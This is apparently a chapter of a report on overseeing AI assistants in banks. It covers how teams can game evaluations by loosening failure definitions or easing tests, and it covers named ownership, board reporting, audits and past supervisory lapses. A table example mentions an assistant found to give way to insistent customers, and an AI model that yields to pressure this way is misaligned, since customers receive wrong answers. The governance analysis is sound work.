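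The team may be right about the definition. To check whether it is also right about the new version, the bank can have people regrade both versions' replies under the new definition, without knowing which version wrote each one. If the current version then has three severe failures, the new one still has more than twice as many. The graders should also recheck replies that counted as minor failures or passes. An honest attempt to improve a definition will probably make some grades worse, so a reviewer should be suspicious if every change helps the new version.

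A reviewer can also check whether anyone proposed the definition before the test results arrived, and whether the person who proposed it wanted the release. Even if the new definition is sensible, the team chose it after seeing these results, so the new version should have to pass again on questions the team hasn't seen.

A team can also leave the pass mark alone and make the test easier. It might drop long conversations, use a more lenient judge model or remove a difficult topic. In the earlier example, removing the questions about dispute deadlines would lower the overall failure rate from 0.65% to 0.5% without improving any answers. The bank should store the questions, grading instructions and judge model's version with each result so that a reviewer can repeat the old test.

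AI companies sometimes revise their rules in similar circumstances. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the tests and safeguards it requires as its models become more capable, originally called for testing models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and in the same revision it extended the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test frequently at the expense of testing more thoroughly and developing better methods.

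Anthropic loosened a rule that it had just broken, though its three-day delay was trivial compared with JPMorgan Chase's months of breaches, and it published both the lapse and the new rule. Outsiders can partly check its reason for the change by comparing the published results of later tests with earlier ones. A bank team that asks for a looser pass mark should likewise have to say what improvement it expects in return and when reviewers can check for it.

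## Who is accountable and what supervisors check

A reviewer can hold a team to a promise only if someone wrote it down and a particular person is accountable for it. Banks therefore add a last layer to model risk management, made up of named owners, reports to the board, written records and internal audit. Supervisors examine all of this from outside the bank. In both 2012 and 2022, supervisors had clear warnings about a bank's models and did too little in response.

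### A name for every system

The opinion article in American Banker ends with a test of whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes ("not the committee, not the function, the human") without making a phone call first.

Committees make poor owners because each member can assume that another is dealing with a problem. If the customer-service assistant's error rate doubles over a weekend and a committee of nine owns it, all nine may wait until Monday's meeting to act. A single owner helps only if that person can see the logs, delay a release and switch the assistant off. A junior product manager who can do none of these would be blamed for problems they had no power to fix.

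According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's examiner framework suggests that a bank's board and senior managers may identify both accountable executives and owners of individual uses. For the assistant, the accountable executive might be the head of customer service, and the owner might be the manager who runs the system day to day, with a deputy covering holidays.

Agents that pass work to one another need an additional owner who is responsible for the whole process. Suppose one agent decides whether a fee was wrong and a second pays the refund. If the first misreads an account, the second still pays as instructed, and its owner can truthfully report no errors.

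The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI. According to a footnote, "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, but the footnote doesn't name that person. The accompanying bulletin is more useful for identifying who is accountable, because James M. Gallagher, the chief national bank examiner, signed it, according to Newsroom America.

### What the board needs to see

A board can't follow hundreds of systems, so someone has to choose what to report to it. Morrison Foerster's summary of the framework suggests that internal reports may cover material uses and their owners, significant changes, exceptions to controls, incidents, and compensation or other remedies for customers. The board may also set a risk appetite for AI (how much risk it will accept), although the OCC does not require a separate one.

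A quarterly entry for the assistant could be four lines long:

- Severe failures were 0.3% of sampled conversations, against a limit of 0.5%.
- The team released 2 of 50 changes without the required test.
- One exception to the refund cap expires on 30 June.
- The assistant gave 2,300 customers a wrong deadline for disputing a payment, and staff have reached 1,900 of them.

A director who reads this can ask about the other 400 customers and the two untested changes, which a rating of "AI risk: green" would leave out.

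The risk department should decide which incidents are material enough for the board report, because the project team has an interest in keeping the list short and directors won't see what is left out. At UBS before 2008, senior managers saw only net figures, which left out the holdings that later caused the bank heavy losses.

### A file that a stranger could use

The 2011 guidance called for documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it works, its assumptions and its limits. JPMorgan Chase's faulty VaR model depended instead on the man who had built it.

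A bank can test its file on the assistant by giving it to a capable employee who has never worked on the project. The employee tries to find out what the assistant told a certain customer on 12 March about disputing a payment, which document the answer came from, who approved that version, and how to restore the previous one. If the employee can do this within a day without calling the team, the file is good enough.

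| Part of the file | Useful entry | Paper exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A name, a deputy and what each may switch off | "Digital Services Committee" |
| Purpose | Answers existing customers about fees, cards and disputed payments; gives no investment advice | "Improves customer experience" |
| Test result | Four severe failures in 3,000 conversations, with a link to every graded reply | "Validated" |
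| Challenge | Reviewer suspected that the assistant gave way to insistent customers; 400 test questions confirmed it; release delayed by nine days | "Challenge discussed and noted" |
| Changes | Model version, prompts, documents, test and approver for each release | "Minor updates" |
| Incidents | What went wrong, how many customers it affected and what the bank did for them | "No material incidents" |

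Supervisors have sometimes encouraged banks to focus on paperwork. Open Banker's *Good Intentions — Bad Results* argues that examiners and banks both came to focus too much on process. Because examiners insisted, banks kept almost word-for-word minutes of management meetings and logs of "effective challenge", and these records "created the appearance of action".

Reviewers can easily fill a log of challenges with trivial questions. If only two of a year's 120 entries led to a new test, a delay or a change, the assistant may be excellent or the questions may be too easy. Reading ten entries would probably show which is true.

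The American Banker article also distinguishes a policy from evidence that people follow it. A bank may forbid staff to put confidential client information into unapproved chatbots, but it also needs to know how often staff break the rule and what happens to those who do. The article asks whether banks review prompts in context. A keyword filter would stop a Social Security number but might miss "my client who owns the three bakeries is getting divorced and needs cash".

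Good records needn't take much longer to keep than bad ones. Documenting the 200 changes made to the assistant each year would take 600 hours if an employee spent three hours on each. Software can save the version, prompts and test results automatically, so the employee only has to write why the team made the change and what worried the reviewer.

### What internal auditors check

Internal auditors check the process and don't repeat the validation, so an auditor of the assistant might pick 30 of the year's 200 changes at random and look for the test and approval that each one required. If the team skipped the test for 20 of the 200 changes, the sample has about a 97% chance of including at least one of those 20.

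The auditor can also trace a number to its source. The 0.3% in the board report should lead to the weekly samples, then to the graded conversations, and finally to the logs. If the graded conversations no longer exist, the auditor can report, without grading new ones, that nobody can confirm the figure.

Auditors should check conditions of approval in the same way. JPMorgan Chase's reviewers had asked it to automate its spreadsheets, and it had not done so. An auditor who knew nothing about VaR could have found this by asking for proof that the bank had met each condition.

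A serious weakness of this kind of audit is that a bad procedure can pass if everyone follows it. If the bank tests only the first message of each conversation, all 30 changes in the sample may have perfect records even though the assistant fails in longer conversations. Auditors need enough expertise to ask who assessed the procedure and enough standing to get an answer. UBS's auditors had the expertise to question AAA ratings before 2008, but apparently nobody acted on their warning.

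Examiners look for much of the same evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes examiners asking who owns each control, requesting test results and tracking repairs, and predicts that reviews of AI will work the same way. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Internal and External Audits*, also covers how to assess a bank's auditors, because examiners need to know whether an audit is good enough to rely on.

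### The OCC at JPMorgan Chase

The OCC had about 65 examiners based at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. According to the Senate investigation of the London Whale losses, they received the bank's reports that its Chief Investment Office had broken its value-at-risk (VaR) limit and notice that a new model would sharply lower the office's VaR, but they did not inquire into either.

The examiners also failed to notice when some of the office's monthly reports stopped arriving. In 2010 the OCC had told the office to document its investment decisions better but did not follow up. When newspapers reported the trades in April 2012, the OCC asked questions and at first accepted the bank's assurances.

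JPMorgan Chase made the examiners' job harder by giving them figures for the whole office, which hid the troubled portfolio's losses. But even without the portfolio's own figures, examiners could see that a unit over its risk limit was about to get a model that would report much less risk. If they had asked who had tested the model and how much of the fall in reported risk came from the change of method, the answers could have led them to the spreadsheets.

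The OCC (2013) later published an outside team's recommendations for improving its supervision. They included bringing private-sector experts into the examination force and sending key supervisory decisions to more senior committees.

### The Federal Reserve at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. In May 2022 examiners had criticised its board's oversight, its risk management and its internal audit.

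The Federal Reserve was then slow to make the bank act. It lowered the bank's rating in August 2022 and started preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems, but was still working on it when the bank failed seven months later. Examiners did not formally criticise the bank's interest-rate modelling until November 2022, seven months after the bank had ended its breach by assuming that depositors would keep their money there longer.

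The review attributed the delay partly to a policy change that had weakened requirements for banks of this size and encouraged less assertive supervision. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before drawing conclusions. They had the legal power to escalate, but that power is of limited use in a fast-moving crisis if every step takes months.

### How much reassurance should a bank take from its examiners?

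The two cases suggest that a lack of concerns from examiners is weak evidence that a model works. Examiners also depend heavily on information from the bank. Suppose a bank's reviewers miss 30% of serious faults and examiners would miss 60%. If they worked independently, both would miss only 18% of the faults. But if examiners see only the faults that the reviewers report, 30% go undetected.

Examiners have too little time to reliably find rare failures by reading the assistant's conversations themselves. In two working days, one examiner could check about 320 replies at three minutes each. If 0.3% of replies contained a severe failure, the examiner would have a 38% chance of finding none. Examiners would do better to check whether the bank measures failures properly, and to choose a few dozen conversations from the raw logs to see whether the bank graded them honestly.

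The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) published a proposal to reserve full examinations for the greatest risks, because these examinations are labour-intensive and rigid. Software would check documents and routine requirements, and supervisors would continuously monitor banks' risk reports and internal audits, which would free examiners for difficult questions. But the OCC was already receiving reports from JPMorgan Chase in 2012, so more reports would help only if certain events, such as a change of model during a breach, required a response.

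Tolomia reports that the OCC and the Federal Reserve have so far asked routine questions about AI mainly to gather facts, and have not mandated particular practices. If a bank describes its assistant to an examiner and hears no objection, that does not mean the assistant has been approved.

### Present rules in four countries

| Document | Who it covers | Does it cover language models? | Legal force | Date |
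|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC examiner framework (US) | National banks | Yes, they are its main subject | Resource for examiners; sets no requirements | November 2026 |
| State supervisors' guide (US) | State-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms | Yes | Resource for examiners | September 2026 |
| SS1/23 (Britain) | Banks, building societies and large investment firms with approval to use their own models for capital | Yes, if they meet its broad definition of a model | Supervisory expectations | In force since May 2024 |
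| E-23 (Canada) | Federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Yes, its definition includes AI methods | Supervisory expectations | Issued September 2025; takes effect May 2027 |
| AI risk guidelines (Singapore) | All financial institutions, in proportion to their risk | Yes, including agents | Guidelines; a departure is not an offence but can affect the supervisor's assessment | Proposed November 2025, with a 12-month transition once final |

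On governance, an examiner using the OCC's framework might ask who is accountable for the assistant, whether the inventory is complete, and who had the authority to stop the assistant at each stage. Separate components of the framework cover reporting, documentation, and internal audit with independent challenge. The framework isn't binding, but banks typically follow such guidance closely, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026).

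The Conference of State Bank Supervisors released the state guide on 16 September, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. The guide covers generative AI, which the federal model risk guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026). It also covers nonbanks, which matters because many mortgage lenders and payment companies have no federal bank examiner. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting expectations for how banks document its use, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

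Britain's SS1/23 covers model risk in general, but it allows a model's output to be qualitative, so it can apply to an assistant that produces text. It also comes closest to the American Banker article's demand for a named person to be accountable. Banks should give overall responsibility for model risk management to a senior manager whom the regulator can hold personally accountable. The 2026 American guidance is less specific about who is accountable.

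Canada's supervisor wants institutions to rate the risk of each model and match their controls to the rating. Singapore's proposal, the most specific to AI, would have institutions keep an inventory of AI uses and rank them by impact, complexity and how much the institution relies on them.

None of the five documents is a statute, and none states how often an assistant may be wrong. The British and Canadian supervisors expect banks to comply and can put pressure on those that don't, whereas the OCC expressly says it does not expect compliance. European supervisors are also pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from AI-related disruption, according to Anand and colleagues.

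The American agencies could still go further. In April 2026 they promised a request for information on AI, but by early December they did not appear to have issued it. An earlier request dates from March 2021, and Greenfield (2022) cited it in testimony to Congress on behalf of the OCC. It predates ChatGPT, so the answers would be of little help with assistants and agents.

### Was it right to exclude generative AI?

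The American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance, saying it allows room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has taken a similar position on AI more broadly. In July she called for lighter oversight of low-risk uses (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

Stanley defends the exclusion by arguing that the old rules don't fit these systems. He says validating them before use is "nearly impossible" because providers keep updating them and employees keep finding new uses for them. He also argues that a bank may be less safe if it delays a defensive tool such as Anthropic's Mythos, which finds software vulnerabilities, because attackers won't wait for the bank to validate it.

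The point about delay is persuasive for security software but much less so for a customer-service assistant, where an extra month of testing would mostly be an inconvenience. The claim about validation seems too strong, since a bank can keep the model version fixed and validate one use at a time.

The main objection in the American Banker article is that the agencies did not replace the old framework. Examiners will still ask a bank how it challenges and monitors its agents, and the bank has to guess what answer would satisfy them. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general urged Congress in September to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

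The article weakens its case by citing a finding that the 2011 guidance was a "rule". The finding came from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and concerned a law that requires agencies to submit rules to Congress. That law defines "rule" broadly enough to include non-binding guidance, so the finding doesn't show that the 2011 guidance was enforceable.

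Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took a position between the two. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), he argued that federal guidance had stopped short of rules, but that examiners already had tools for making sure AI systems operate safely.

The OCC's framework has since narrowed the gap by showing national banks what examiners may ask. It still doesn't settle, for example, whether an assistant that talks to customers needs an independent test before release. A short set of minimum requirements would probably be better than either the old guidance or the current lack of guidance. A named owner, a written purpose, a test before release, usable logs and a working off switch would suit almost any technology, because none of them depends on how the model works. The main danger is that examiners would gradually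 add many more requirements, much as they treated parts of the 2011 guidance as a checklist.

### Organisations with no examiner

A hotel chain might use the same kind of assistant to answer questions about cancellations. If the assistant gives guests the wrong terms, nobody comparable to a bank examiner will routinely visit, demand the logs and return to see whether the chain has fixed the fault. Nor will anyone compare its errors with those of other hotels using the same language model. (Some other industries, such as aviation, do have inspectors, though they may not look at a chatbot.)

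Courts can compel a company to produce documents, but usually only after the harm has occurred and only as far as the case requires. Insurance may not cover the loss. According to the American Banker article, insurers have had standard wording since January 2026 for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, and suppliers' contracts cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If the chain pays its supplier $200,000 a year and a fault costs $3 million, the chain could recover at most $200,000 from the supplier under such a cap.

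The chain's board can hire an outside reviewer with a written right to see the raw logs and report directly to the board. But a company that dislikes the findings can replace the reviewer, which a bank can't do with its examiner. Appointing the reviewer for three years and agreeing in advance to publish the main findings would make the reviewer harder to replace.
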